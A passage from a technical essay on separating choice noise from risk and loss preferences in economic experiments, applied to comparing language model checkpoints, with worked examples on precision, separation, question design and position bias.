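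The reversal shows that noise distorts the comparison, but ability and risk aversion could still be related. To look for a remaining relationship, Andersson and colleagues fitted a choice model to data from the 1,396 people who completed both lists. The model lets r vary randomly from choice to choice and includes a probability of answering at random. The table shows how much the fitted r changed for each additional puzzle solved.

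| Lists used | Treatment of noise | Change in r per puzzle | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-switch | same for everyone | −0.0148 | 1% level |
| Late-switch | same for everyone | +0.0011 | not significant |
| Both | same for everyone | −0.0088 | 10% level |
| Both | can vary with ability and other traits | −0.0065 | not significant |

When the model used the same noise level for everyone, the estimate again depended on the list. Using both lists made the apparent effect smaller, and letting noise vary reduced it further. People with higher scores had more consistent risk attitudes and gave fewer random answers. When the model used only the early-switch list, the estimate stayed at −0.0130 and remained significant even when noise could vary.

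The change from −0.0088 to −0.0065 is small, however, given a standard error of about 0.004 on each estimate, so the loss of significance is weak evidence that the true relationship is zero. In the earlier fit by Andersson, Tyran and colleagues, which used a different model of noise, the estimate shrank more, from −0.010 to −0.004. The change of sign between the lists is stronger evidence of a distortion than either fit, because it does not depend on a particular choice model.

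Other relationships remained after the correction. People who scored higher on agreeableness in a personality test were more risk averse, and the estimate barely changed when noise could vary (0.0067 before and 0.0069 after). The same was true of openness to experience. Allowing for differences in noise therefore does not remove every difference in fitted preferences.

### The size of the error in a Canadian experiment

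The Danish correlations are small, so they reveal little about how far noise can move one person's estimate. Belzil and Jagelka (2025) estimate this in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, using data on 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, who each made 55 choices between a safer and a riskier gamble.

Thirty of these questions were relatively simple. The payoffs stayed the same within each list, and the probability of the higher payoff rose by a tenth from row to row. The other 25 were more complex because the payoffs changed and the pattern was harder to see. Almost 90% of the students never reversed their choices within a list of simple questions, for example by returning to the safer gamble after the riskier one had become more attractive. About two-thirds of the students reversed a choice at least once on the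 complex questions.

In the model that Belzil and Jagelka fitted, a student pays enough attention to choose the preferred gamble with probability E and otherwise tosses a coin. The probability of a risky choice is therefore

P(risky) = E × P(risky gamble preferred) + (1 − E)/2

This is the same kind of noise as in the safe-choice formula, with e = 1 − E, except that E can vary with the question's complexity, the amount at stake and the question's position in the session. The median student's E was close to 1 on the simple questions and about 0.6 on the complex ones. That difference is about as large as the fall in e from 0.4 to 0 in the earlier example.

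They then estimated each student's CRRA coefficient with and without inattention in the model. The table shows the medians.

| Questions | Inattention left out | Inattention included |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Complex | 0.91 | 0.60 |

On the complex questions, leaving out inattention made the median student look about 50% more risk averse. The true coefficients are unknown, so this figure depends on the model being right. Including inattention brought the results from the two kinds of question closer together, which gives the model some support if both kinds measure the same attitude to risk. The model without inattention still had a noise parameter for variation in r, so the error came from leaving out one kind of noise rather than all of it.

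The direction of the error varied between students. Belzil and Jagelka give the example of a person who would make nine risky choices and one safe choice if fully attentive. If that person guessed every time, they would make about five of each and look more risk averse than they are. Guessing would make someone who prefers mostly safe options look less risk averse. To test this, Belzil and Jagelka used the corrected estimate of r to calculate how often each student should have chosen the riskier gamble on the complex questions. This share accounted for 47% of the variation in the error between students. Adding each student's level of inattention, and allowing the two factors to reinforce each other, raised this to 72%. Students who were inattentive and should have chosen mostly risky gambles had the largest upward errors.

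The problem is not limited to choices between two options. The students also answered five questions with six gambles each, where an analyst can read a value of r directly from the chosen gamble. According to Belzil and Jagelka, the value measured in this way is, on average,

measured r = E × true r + (1 − E) × average r implied by the six options

If the true r is 0.6, E is 0.6 and the options imply an average r of 1.5, the measured value is 0.96. If E rose to 1, the measured value would fall to 0.6, and the person would seem to have become much less risk averse. The direction of the apparent change now depends on whether the true r is above or below the average implied by the options, so the choice of extreme options also affects the result.

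### What carries over to language models

Most of the arithmetic also applies to language models if we compare two checkpoints instead of two people. The less random checkpoint corresponds to the person with the higher test score, and the list of questions determines whether that checkpoint looks more or less cautious than the other.

A coin toss is equally likely to spoil an easy choice and a hard one, but under the logistic rule, which follows from sampling a one-token answer, mistakes are most common when the two utilities are close. So the size of the bias under this rule depends on the utility differences in all the rows as well as on where the switch occurs. The table applies the logistic rule to the two Danish lists for an agent with r = 0.25, using the CRRA formula and payoffs in crowns.

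| Precision k | Expected safe choices, early-switch list | Expected safe choices, late-switch list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| No limit | 3 | 7 |

When k rises from 0.2 to 1, the agent still looks less risk averse on the early-switch list and more risk averse on the late-switch list. The change is more than twice as large on the late-switch list, so averaging the two counts would still suggest that risk aversion rose.

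The error could be much larger for language models than it was in the Danish data, where test scores explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in safe choices, partly because they are an imperfect guide to how randomly someone answers. Post-training acts directly on the model's output distribution and may change precision a lot. The two Qwen 3 models that Buchanan and Foster fitted, which differ in precision but not in risk aversion, give an idea of how large the error could be. If an analyst had fixed k at the smaller model's 0.311 for both and used only the sample question about portfolios A and B, the fitted b for the larger model would have been −0.011, which means a taste for risk, instead of 0.003.

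Decoding temperature also changes k, so an analyst who fixed k but sampled two identical models at different temperatures would estimate different preferences for them.

Belzil and Jagelka explain inattention as people weighing the effort of thinking against what they stand to gain. This explanation may not apply to a language model, but the bias does not depend on it, because random answers affect a count in the same way whatever causes them. Belzil and Jagelka also found that noise varied with the type of question, which is a reason to check whether a language model's precision does too before using a value of k from one question format in another.

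Noise is easier to measure in a language model than in the people the economists studied, so an analyst has little reason to fix the precision or leave it out. The Danish participants answered each row once, so one person's noise was visible only as inconsistency between rows. A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times, and if its weights are public, the analyst can read the log-odds gap directly.

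Results for individual questions are also more informative than averages. A rise in precision alone cannot move the choice probability across 50% on a single question, but it can move an average over several questions across 50%. Suppose the log-odds gaps in favour of the riskier gamble are 3, −0.5 and −0.5 on three questions. The model then takes the riskier gamble 57% of the time on average. If training multiplies every gap by ten, the average falls to 34%. The model would appear to have gone from favouring risk to avoiding it, although its preferred option on each question has not changed.

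## Why adding a noise parameter does not always solve the problem

Estimating a separate precision k for each version avoids the errors of a fixed k only if two conditions hold. The questions must make it possible to distinguish a change in k from a change in preferences, and the randomness must enter the choices as the logistic rule assumes. If either condition fails, the software still returns a value for every parameter, and the fit often looks good.

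### Loss-only questions and the product kλ

If both options can only lose money, the loss-aversion parameter λ multiplies every term in both utilities. With no curvature (α = 1), the log-odds gap is then

log(P(A)/P(B)) = kλ(L_B − L_A)

where L_A and L_B are the expected losses. Choices depend only on the product kλ. Suppose option A loses 10 for certain and option B loses 16 or nothing on a coin flip. The expected losses are 10 and 8, so the gap is −2kλ. An agent with λ = 2 and k = 0.5 chooses A 12% of the time, and so does an agent with λ = 1 and k = 1. More answers, or more questions of the same kind, would not tell them apart.

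An analyst can easily detect this failure by running the fit from several starting values. The estimates of λ and k change in opposite directions from run to run, while their product and the quality of the fit stay the same.

Adding gain-only questions makes the estimate of λ stable, but a change in precision may still look like a change in preference. Gain-only questions don't involve λ, so they determine k. Loss-only questions determine kλ, and dividing kλ by k gives λ. This assumes that the agent is equally precise about gains and losses. Suppose that utility differences are multiplied by 0.5 in gain-only questions and by 0.75 in loss-only questions, so the fitted λ is 1.5. If post-training triples the first factor and doubles the second, both become 1.5 and the fitted λ falls to 1.

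The analyst would report that loss aversion has disappeared, although no indifference point among the gains or among the losses has moved. The model might still be indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin flip that wins 15 or loses 10, which implies λ = 1.5 as before. Only questions that mix gains and losses can reveal this indifference.

Ge and colleagues, who point out the kλ problem, asked each question in a gain version and a loss version and never mixed gains and losses in one gamble. Their main analysis therefore drops λ and fits one precision for gains and another for losses. They treat the ratio of the two precisions as a stand-in for loss aversion, but it has the same weakness as the fitted λ above, because it also rises when an agent becomes more consistent about losses.

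The wrong split between λ and k can also affect other parameters. Ge and colleagues fitted both versions of the model to the choices of 360 people who saw the same gambles. With separate precisions, the exponent on payoffs was 0.87 and the probability-weighting parameter was 0.79, both fairly close to the neutral value of 1. With λ and a single k, the same choices gave 0.04 and 0.13, which would mean extreme risk aversion and a severe distortion of probabilities. The mean squared error was 0.004 in both cases, so the errors did not favor either version. Each fit also estimated four parameters from only six questions. Even with separate precisions, the 95% interval for the exponent ran from 0.32 to 3.59.

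### Risk aversion and the scale of utility

Under CRRA utility, r determines which gamble the agent prefers, but it also changes the size of the utility difference. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) compares $5 for certain with a gamble that pays $60 with 10% probability and $1 otherwise. An agent is indifferent when r is about 0.19 and prefers the $5 at any higher value. The table applies the CRRA formula and the logistic rule to this choice.

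| r | Utility of gamble minus utility of $5 | Chance of choosing the gamble at k = 1 | k with the same chance as r = 0.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% | none |
| 0.5 | −1.12 | 25% | 1 |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% | 0.89 |
| 1 | −1.20 | 23% | 0.94 |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% | 1.6 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% | 5.0 |

The last column shows how r and k trade off. An agent with r = 0.5 and k = 1 answers this question the same way as an agent with r = 5 and k = 5. Questions with other indifference points help to tell the two agents apart, but a large r usually requires a large k to explain the same degree of consistency.

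In the third column, the chance of choosing the gamble falls until r reaches about 0.75 and then rises, which is the reversal mentioned in the background section. At k = 1, agents with r = 0.5 and r = 1.15 both choose the gamble 25% of the time.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the chance of choosing the riskier gamble rises with r over some range for every pair of gambles in which agents with low r prefer the riskier one and agents with high r prefer the safer one. Let D(r) be the utility of the riskier gamble minus that of the safer one. The chance of choosing the riskier gamble is an increasing function of kD(r), so it rises with r wherever D rises. If all payoffs are at least 1, CRRA utility approaches zero as r grows, and so does D. But D is negative wherever the agent prefers the safer gamble, so it has to rise to approach zero.

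They also show that D eventually rises without interruption. D increases with r exactly when the safer gamble has the higher expected value of −∂u/∂r, the rate at which utility falls as r rises. This quantity is itself an increasing utility function of the payoff, and its own risk aversion grows without limit as r does. An agent with that utility function would end up judging gambles by their worst payoff, and on that basis the safer gamble wins. (If the two gambles share their worst outcomes, the proof first removes the shared part.)

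The turning point is the same for every k but depends on the unit of money, because switching from dollars to cents multiplies D by 100^(1−r), which is 10 at r = 0.5 and 0.01 at r = 2. In the example, this switch lowers the turning point from 0.75 to about 0.34. If the analyst estimates k separately for each version, the estimate of k adjusts for the change of unit and the fitted r stays the same. If the versions share one k but differ in r, the fitted values can depend on the unit.

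A fixed k also limits how high the fitted r can go. Suppose training raises a model's precision from 1 to 3 while r stays at 0.5, so that the model takes the $5 about 97% of the time. With k held at 1, no value of r gives a predicted rate above 78%. The maximum likelihood estimate is r = 0.75, where the predicted rate is closest to 97%.

Apesteguia and Ballester looked for these effects in 7,928 choices that 253 Danish adults made in a different experiment from the one described earlier. They ranked the adults by how often each chose the riskier gamble and fitted the model to smaller and smaller groups of the most risk averse. They also repeated two of the fits with k held at its value for the full sample.

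| Group | r, with k estimated | Estimated k | r, with k held at 0.275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.66 | 0.275 | 0.66 |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.03 | 4.6 | 0.69 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.47 | 129 | 0.71 |

With k fixed, the most cautious fifth looked almost the same as everyone else. Estimating k revealed a large difference in r, but k also rose by a factor of about 470. Part of that rise only offsets smaller utility differences, so it does not mean that the cautious group was 470 times as consistent. For example, one pair in the experiment was an even chance of 3,850 or 100 crowns against an even chance of 2,000 or 1,600. When r goes from 0.66 to 1.47, the utility difference on this pair shrinks by a factor of about 74, so k has to rise by the same factor to keep the log-odds gap the same. The estimate of k was 129 with a standard error of 118, so the data barely determined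 it.

When Apesteguia and Ballester put the noise in the risk-aversion parameter r instead of in the utilities, they estimated r at 0.75 for all participants and 1.87 for the most cautious fifth. The precision parameter hardly changed (2.5 and 2.7). This stability favours the model with noise in r, but it does not prove that the higher values of r are right, since nobody knows the participants' true preferences.

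There are three warning signs when comparing two versions of a language model: r and k rise together, k has a very large standard error, or estimates of r bunch below a ceiling when k is fixed. If both parameters rose, an analyst should calculate the log-odds gaps on the actual questions before concluding that the model has become less random.

### How far the monotonicity criticism goes

Henk Keffert and Nikolaus Schweizer reply in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* that it is wrong to require a more risk-averse agent to be less likely to choose the riskier gamble in every pair of gambles. That requirement assumes that a more risk-averse agent always prefers the safer gamble more strongly. They measure the strength of a preference by the compensating premium, the amount someone would have to add to every payoff of the worse gamble to make it as good as the better one.

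In one of Keffert and Schweizer's examples, both gambles have the same worst payoff, 4. Otherwise, the safer gamble pays 10 and the riskier one pays 9 or 12 with equal probability. The premium is zero for an agent with r = 4.91, peaks at r = 6 and then declines towards zero, because an extremely risk-averse agent considers only the worst payoff, which is the same in both gambles. Such an agent's choices could reasonably drift back towards 50/50. Keffert and Schweizer conclude that pairs like this are bad questions for measuring risk aversion and do not count against a choice model.

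They would require the chance of a risky choice to fall as risk aversion rises only in questions where the premium rises with risk aversion. This still covers many standard questions, including any choice between a gamble and a certain amount and, under CRRA utility, choices between two-outcome gambles with the same probabilities.

Their defence does not justify adding noise to CRRA expected utility. In the example with $5 for certain, the premium rises from about $2.77 at r = 1 to $3.54 at r = 2, while the chance of choosing the gamble rises from 23% to 33%. As the agent's preference for the $5 gets stronger, the model predicts that the agent will choose the $5 less often. Keffert and Schweizer share this criticism, and their own model adds the noise to the premium instead.

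They also used the data from the 253 Danish adults to estimate a separate r for each person. When the model gave everyone the same noise level, the estimates fell in a narrow range, as expected from the table above. When it also gave each person their own noise level, the estimates mostly agreed with those from models without the scale problem. Freeing k therefore improves the estimates of r, even though k remains hard to interpret.

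### Separation

Post-training can also make a model so consistent that we can no longer determine its preferences from its choices. Suppose a model always accepts a coin flip that wins 20 or loses 12, and always rejects one that wins 20 or loses 16. If utility is linear except for a weight λ on losses, the utilities of the two bets are 10 − 6λ and 10 − 8λ. The first is positive if λ is below 1.67 and the second is negative if λ is above 1.25, so any λ between these values explains every answer.

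For any such λ, raising k moves the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and improves the fit, so no finite value of k is best. Statisticians call this separation. Collecting more answers to the same two questions does not help if each question keeps getting the same answer.

Fitting software has to stop searching at some point, and an upper bound on k can make it stop. The table shows the λ that maximises the likelihood under different bounds, given equal numbers of answers to the two bets.

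| Upper bound on k | Fitted λ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.81 |
| 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 1.43 |

In every row, k equals its bound. With a bound of 0.1, the estimate of λ falls outside the range that the choices allow. Higher bounds bring the estimate closer to 1.43, the value at which the first bet's utility is as far above zero as the second bet's is below it. This value comes from the two bets the analyst picked, and the model's true λ could be anywhere between 1.25 and 1.67.

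When k is very high, the estimate of λ can depend on where the fit starts. With k = 1000, λ = 1.3 and λ = 1.6 both predict the observed choices so well that the gradient is effectively zero, and the optimizer immediately returns its starting value. Running the fit from many starting points and keeping the best one does not solve this, because the fits are equally good to within rounding error.

Where the choices do not determine λ, a Bayesian estimate depends on the prior, the probability distribution over parameter values that the analyst specifies before seeing the data. If k is very large, the choices rule out values of λ outside the range from 1.25 to 1.67 but do not distinguish between values inside it, so within that range the posterior has the shape of the prior. If the prior for λ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, the posterior mean is 1.34 when the prior is centred on 1,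 and 1.61 when it is centred on the human benchmark of 2.25. A prior that favours small values of k would also shift the estimate of λ, much as a low upper bound on k would.

This can create a false preference change in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose the true λ is 1.5 throughout and training raises k from 0.5 to 10. Before training, the model accepts the first bet 62% of the time and the second 27% of the time, and these rates give the correct λ. After training, it accepts the first bet more than 99.99% of the time and almost never accepts the second. A few hundred answers would probably all be identical for each bet, and a fit that caps k at 10 or more could report a λ of 1.43. Loss aversion would seem to have fallen slightly, but the 1.43 only reflects where the software stopped.

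The clearest sign of separation is a k at its bound, together with fitted probabilities that are all close to 0 or 1. Standard errors may be enormous or misleadingly small. Ge and colleagues kept every parameter between 0.01 and 1,000 and used a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new answers from the fitted model and refits the model to each set. If the fitted probabilities are almost 0 or 1, every simulated set is nearly the same. Several of their 95% intervals for precision have zero width, such as 832 to 832 for DeepSeek-R1, probably because moving the optimiser from its starting value would not have improved the fit. Such an interval can look like a very exact measurement when the data barely constrain the parameter.

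Separated choices still contain some information. For example, if the old version's λ was clearly 2, a new version whose choices require a λ between 1.25 and 1.67 has become less loss averse, whatever its precision. So it is better to report the range than a single value. Reading the logits can remove the problem completely. In the example above, the log-odds gaps after training are 10 and −20, and only k = 10 and λ = 1.5 produce both.

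### Noise in the preference parameters

The logistic rule assumes that the agent's preferences are the same for every choice and that the noise comes afterwards. But the preferences may also vary from one choice to the next. *Noisy Parameters in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2016) shows that this variation does not average out, even if it is symmetric, with as many draws above the central value as below it.

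Their example is a choice between $5 for certain and a coin flip for $10 or nothing. The utility of a payoff x is x^α, so α = 1 means indifference to risk and a lower α means risk aversion. For each choice, the agent draws a new α, with every value between 0.4 and 1.4 equally likely. The average is 0.9, which is slightly risk averse, and 60% of the draws favour the $5. The agent then chooses by the logistic rule with k = 1. In their calculation, it takes the coin flip 53% of the time.

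The reason is that the utility difference is not a straight line in α. The table shows the lowest, middle and highest draws.

| α | Utility of coin flip minus utility of $5 | Chance of choosing the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.65 | 34% |
| 0.9 | −0.29 | 43% |
| 1.4 | 3.04 | 95% |

A risk-averse draw leads to a weak preference for the $5, which the logistic noise often overturns. A strongly risk-seeking draw makes choosing the coin flip almost certain. The few strong preferences outweigh the many weak ones in the average.

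This matters for a model that loses randomness in training. If k grows without limit and α varies as before, the agent takes the coin flip whenever α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. If α stops varying and stays at 0.9, with k still at 1, the agent takes the coin flip 43% of the time. In both cases the agent goes from choosing the coin flip more than half the time to less than half, with no change in its average α. The rule that a rise in precision cannot move the choice rate on a single question across 50% therefore holds only if the preferences behind the answers do not vary.

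A model's trade-off between risk and return, α, does not vary across one-token answers to a fixed prompt, because the model computes the same logits each time. It can vary when the analyst pools answers across different wordings, or lets the model write out its reasoning before it chooses. Each wording or line of reasoning can lead to a different trade-off, so the pooled answers can mix several values of α. Training could reduce this variation as well as the randomness of the final draw.

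Fitting k does not correct the error. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) simulated agents whose α varied by up to 0.5 in either direction, then fitted a model with logistic noise only. The fitted α was too high for strongly risk-averse agents and too low for agents with a high average α, so those with an average of 1, 1.1 or 1.2 all appeared risk averse. When the fitted model allowed α to vary, the estimates were close to the true averages. The data were simulated and the second model had the right form by construction, so the results show that the bias can occur but not how large it is in real data.

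In another set of simulations, Bhatia and Loomes varied the parameter that governs probability weighting. Agents who weighted probabilities correctly on average appeared to overweight small ones, a pattern researchers usually take as evidence for prospect theory. A change in the amount of variation between two versions of a model could therefore also look like a change in probability weighting.

They also describe a man and a woman who each choose between $5 and the coin flip. The man takes the coin flip 53% of the time and the woman 47%, so he seems to like risk more. But if his α varies and hers does not, his average α is about 0.9 and hers is about 0.95, which makes him more risk averse than her.

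An analyst can look for signs of this kind of noise in how often the agent makes outright mistakes, such as picking a gamble that is worse on every count. Varying preference parameters cannot produce these mistakes on their own. According to Bhatia and Loomes, people sometimes make them, but much less often than logistic noise alone predicts, which suggests that both kinds of noise are present.

Changing the size of the stakes can also help locate the noise. Under CRRA utility, multiplying every payoff by 100 does not change which gamble an agent prefers, so if all the noise is in r, the choice probabilities stay the same. If the noise is instead added to the utilities and r = 0.5, the log-odds gaps should become ten times as large. If separate fits to small and large stakes give very different values of k, the noise probably enters somewhere other than the model assumes.

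Noise and preferences may not always be separable, even in principle. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion (2021)* attributes randomness in people's choices to imprecise cognitive processes, similar to those that make someone judge the relative size of two stimuli differently from one trial to the next. If the same imprecision also produces some of the apparent risk aversion, reducing the imprecision would move the indifference points too. The trade-offs would then have changed, as an analyst might report, but it would be a mistake to treat the loss of randomness as a separate event.

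## Designing choice questions that can tell the two apart

An analyst can avoid many of these failures by choosing questions that work for both versions of the model, even if one is far more consistent than the other.

### Placing questions around the indifference point

A question helps measure a preference only if agents with different plausible preferences would answer it differently. *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) gives two questions that fail this test. In the first, option A pays 18 with 37% probability and otherwise 41, and option B pays 8 with 2% probability and otherwise 56. In the second, C pays 27 with 76% probability and otherwise 47, and D pays 29 with 12% probability and otherwise 45. A risk-averse agent with utility x^0.8 and choice sensitivity k = 0.12 chooses B 74% of the time and D 63% of the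 time. A risk-seeking agent with utility x^1.2 and k = 0.0188 chooses them at the same rates, to the nearest percentage point. Both agents prefer B and D, so their answers mostly reflect how consistently they choose the option they prefer.

Each question should have an indifference point within the plausible range of preferences. For two portfolios, that point is the return difference divided by the risk difference. For a coin flip that wins G or loses L, it is the ratio G/L, if utility has no curvature. The analyst can list the indifference points and check that some lie above the expected preference and some below it.

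The spacing of the questions also matters. Suppose λ is 1.5 in both versions and training raises k from 0.5 to 10, as in the earlier example of separation. On coin flips with a possible gain of 20, both versions are indifferent at a possible loss of 13.3. The old version accepts between 5% and 95% of the time for any loss from 5.5 to 21.2, but the new version does so only from 12.9 to 13.7. The table gives approximate standard errors under the logistic rule for two sets of four bets, with 100 answers to each bet.

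| Possible losses | λ, old version | k, old version | λ, new version | k, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12, 16, 20 | 0.04 | 10% of k | separation | separation |
| 13.0, 13.2, 13.4, 13.6 | 0.03 | 119% of k | 0.002 | 9% of k |

Neither set of bets works for both versions. The new version almost always gives identical answers to the widely spaced bets. The old version chooses near 50/50 on all the closely spaced ones, because the log-odds gap is close to zero whatever the value of k. The most informative questions are a little way from indifference. With two questions placed symmetrically around the indifference point, the joint uncertainty about that point and k is smallest when the choice rates are about 82% and 18%.

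It therefore makes sense to ask the questions in two waves, as Buchanan and Foster recommend for sampled choices. The first covers a broad range, and the second adds finer steps near the point where the pilot estimates suggest the model switches. For a post-trained model, the switch may happen within a narrow interval. Both versions of the model should answer every question from both waves, so that their estimates cannot differ because they were asked different questions.

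Smaller stakes can also help. If the prize for winning the coin flip were 2 instead of 20, the new version would accept between 5% and 95% of the time for losses from 0.94 to 1.73, a much wider range relative to the stakes. This works only if the model's log-odds gaps shrink in proportion to the payoffs.

The set should also include questions where the model leans towards the riskier option and questions where it leans towards the safer one. Lost randomness pushes apparent risk aversion in opposite directions on the two kinds, as happened with the Danish lists. An analyst can fit each kind separately, holding k at its old value. If apparent risk aversion falls on one kind and rises on the other, the precision has probably changed.

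In some cases the two errors cancel. In the earlier example with menus 1 and 2, asking two questions like menu 1 for every one like menu 2 would have kept the fitted b at its true value of 0.01, even with k fixed at the wrong value. But the right ratio depends on b, which the analyst doesn't know, so the analyst still needs to estimate k.

### Mixed gambles for loss aversion

Coin flips that mix a gain and a loss can determine λ without any loss-only questions. If the alternative is zero for certain and utility has no curvature, the log-odds gap in favour of the bet is

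(k/2)G − (kλ/2)L

Regressing the gap on G and L gives a coefficient for each, and λ is the coefficient on L divided by the coefficient on G, with the sign reversed. This requires the ratio of gain to loss to vary across bets. If every bet's possible gain is twice its possible loss, the gap is kL(2 − λ)/2, and the answers determine only the product k(2 − λ). An agent with λ = 1.5 and k = 0.4 would then answer every question the same way as one with λ = 1 and k = 0.2.

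The ratios should cover the values of λ the analyst might find. Ratios from 0.5 to 3 would leave some room on both sides of Marks and Vollberg's estimates for language models and the human benchmarks.

Varying the size of the gains as well as the losses helps detect a general dislike of gambling. Suppose a model has λ = 1 and k = 0.4, but training has lowered its log-odds of accepting any bet by 1. On bets that win 20, it is indifferent at a loss of 15, which looks like λ = 1.33. On bets that win 40, it is indifferent at a loss of 35, which looks like λ = 1.14. An analyst who used only the smaller bets would report loss aversion that does not exist. With both sizes, the analyst can separate the dislike of gambling from λ by adding a constant to the regression.

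If utility is curved, with the same exponent α for gains and losses, the model is indifferent when G/L = λ^(1/α). A switch at a ratio of 1.5 could then mean λ = 1.5 with α = 1, or λ = 1.38 with α = 0.8. Gain-only questions help estimate α. Loss-only questions can check whether the model is as precise about losses as about gains, but they should not determine λ.

### Varying return and risk independently

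The same problem arises with portfolios. The log-odds gap on each menu is kΔμ − kbΔR, so the analyst needs to separate the effect of the return difference Δμ from that of the risk difference ΔR. If ΔR is always 100 times Δμ, the gap is k(1 − 100b)Δμ, and the analyst can't estimate b and k separately.

D-optimal selection is a standard way to choose menus that avoid this. It picks the set with the largest value of

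mean(Δμ²) × mean(ΔR²) − (mean(Δμ × ΔR))²

The determinant of the matrix that summarises the information from the menus shows how precisely they can estimate the two coefficients together. A larger determinant means a smaller joint confidence region. If two menus have return differences of 1 and 2 and risk differences of 100 and 200 respectively, the determinant is 2.5 × 25,000 − 250² = 0, so no amount of data from these menus would separate the coefficients. Swapping the two risk differences raises the determinant to 2.5 × 25,000 − 200² = 22,500.

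Buchanan and Foster combined 17 expected returns with 10 standard deviations to make 170 portfolios, which form 14,365 pairs. They removed pairs in which one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk, because every risk-averse agent would prefer that portfolio. An algorithm then selected 680 of the remaining pairs one at a time, each time adding the pair that increased the determinant most. In these pairs a higher return always comes with higher risk, so the differences in return and risk cannot be completely uncorrelated. The analyst can still weaken the correlation by mixing pairs that differ mainly in return with pairs that differ mainly in risk.

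Buchanan and Foster also drew menus at random from the same pool. Across seven open-weight models, the random menus changed the estimate of b by at most 12% but raised the estimate of the logit scale by 7% to 47%. This may be because log-odds gaps grow less than proportionally when utility differences are large, as they tend to be in D-optimal menus. Whatever the cause, an analyst who gave the two versions different menus could mistake the effect of the menus for a change in precision.

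The determinant above works for logits, but with sampled answers, the information from each menu is also multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the options. This factor is 0.25 for a 50/50 choice and about 0.01 for a 99/1 choice, so menus with very large differences contribute little. The best menus then depend on b and k and will usually differ between the two versions, which is another reason to run a pilot.

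D-optimal selection can also leave one combination of parameters poorly measured if it measures the others well. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) contrasts it with E-optimal design, which maximises the information about the worst-measured combination. C-optimal design may be better if the analyst mainly wants to know whether risk aversion changed. Buchanan and Foster describe it as a way to minimise the uncertainty in b alone.

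### Swapping the options

Every question should appear twice, with the options in opposite positions. Suppose a model's utilities favour the riskier portfolio by 1.5 in log-odds, and the model has a bias of 1 towards option A. When the riskier portfolio is A, the log-odds of choosing A over B are 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. When that portfolio is B, they are −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. Half the difference between the two values is 1.5, the preference, and half their sum is 1, the bias.

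The analyst should average log-odds gaps across option orders, not probabilities. *BayesBench* (2026) proves that rotating the options through every position cancels a bias that adds a fixed amount to each probability. In a softmax, however, a bias more naturally adds to the logits, and averaging probabilities does not remove it. In the example, the model chooses the riskier portfolio 92% of the time in one order and 62% in the other. The average probability is 77%, which corresponds to a log-odds gap of 1.23, while averaging the two log-odds gaps gives the correct value of 1.5.

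This can distort the measured change in precision. If training triples both the preference and the bias, the true preference gap rises to 4.5, but the averaged probabilities give a gap of only 2.30. Precision would appear to rise by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.

Position bias matters most on the questions the design relies on. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven open-weight models chose the same position in both orders, meaning that position decided the answer. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons with a real trade-off between them, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had equal fitted utilities.

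The bias also varies between menus. For Qwen 3 8B, it averaged 0.30 towards A on the D-optimal menus and 0.97 towards B on a random set. Qwen 3 14B had an average gap of at least 7 when both options were the same portfolio, compared with an average bias of 1.4 on the D-optimal menus. Measuring the bias once, on identical options, and subtracting it everywhere would therefore be wrong. Swapping the options on every menu avoids this problem, provided each menu's bias is the same in both orders.

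*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that swapping the answers cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position. The half-difference removes both biases, so we don't need to separate them here.

Consistent answers after swapping the option order don't prove that a measurement is good. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a comparison of 41 checkpoints in which averaging each order with its reverse mainly made the answers flip less often, partly because the model settled on the same wrong option.

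### Choosing between logits and sampled answers

Logits are better than sampled answers if the model's weights are public, because log-odds estimated from samples become less precise as choices become more consistent. With n answers, the standard error is approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing a given option.

| Probability of the more likely option | True log-odds | Chance that 20 answers are identical | Standard error with 100 answers | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
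|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 12% | 0.3 | 280 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 82% | 1.0 | 2,500 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 98% | 3.2 | 25,000 |

When a model picks one option with probability 0.99, even 100 answers will all be identical 37% of the time, so the standard errors in the lower rows are only rough guides. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count, which keeps the estimated log-odds finite. Twenty identical answers then give estimated log-odds of 3.7, whether the true value is 4.6 or 9, so a very consistent model looks less consistent than it is. Fitting the choice model to the raw counts from all the questions together avoids this problem, but it still needs some questions on which the model gives both answers.

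A moderate loss of randomness can make b easier to measure. For menus 1 and 2 in the earlier example, with 100 answers to each, Buchanan and Foster's formula gives a standard error for b of about 0.0011 at k = 1 and 0.0007 at k = 3. At k = 10 the standard error rises to 0.007, and in practice the answers would nearly always be separated.

A strong position bias makes sampling even less informative. If the preference gap is 1.5 and the bias towards A is 7, the model chooses A more than 99% of the time in both orders. Twenty answers to each version of the question will usually all be A, so the model will appear indifferent between the portfolios. The logit gaps of 8.5 and 5.5 still reveal the preference.

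Several tokens can stand for the same answer, as with Ansari's integers. Qwen 3 has six tokens for the letter A, counting variants with spaces and in lower case, and Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all six.

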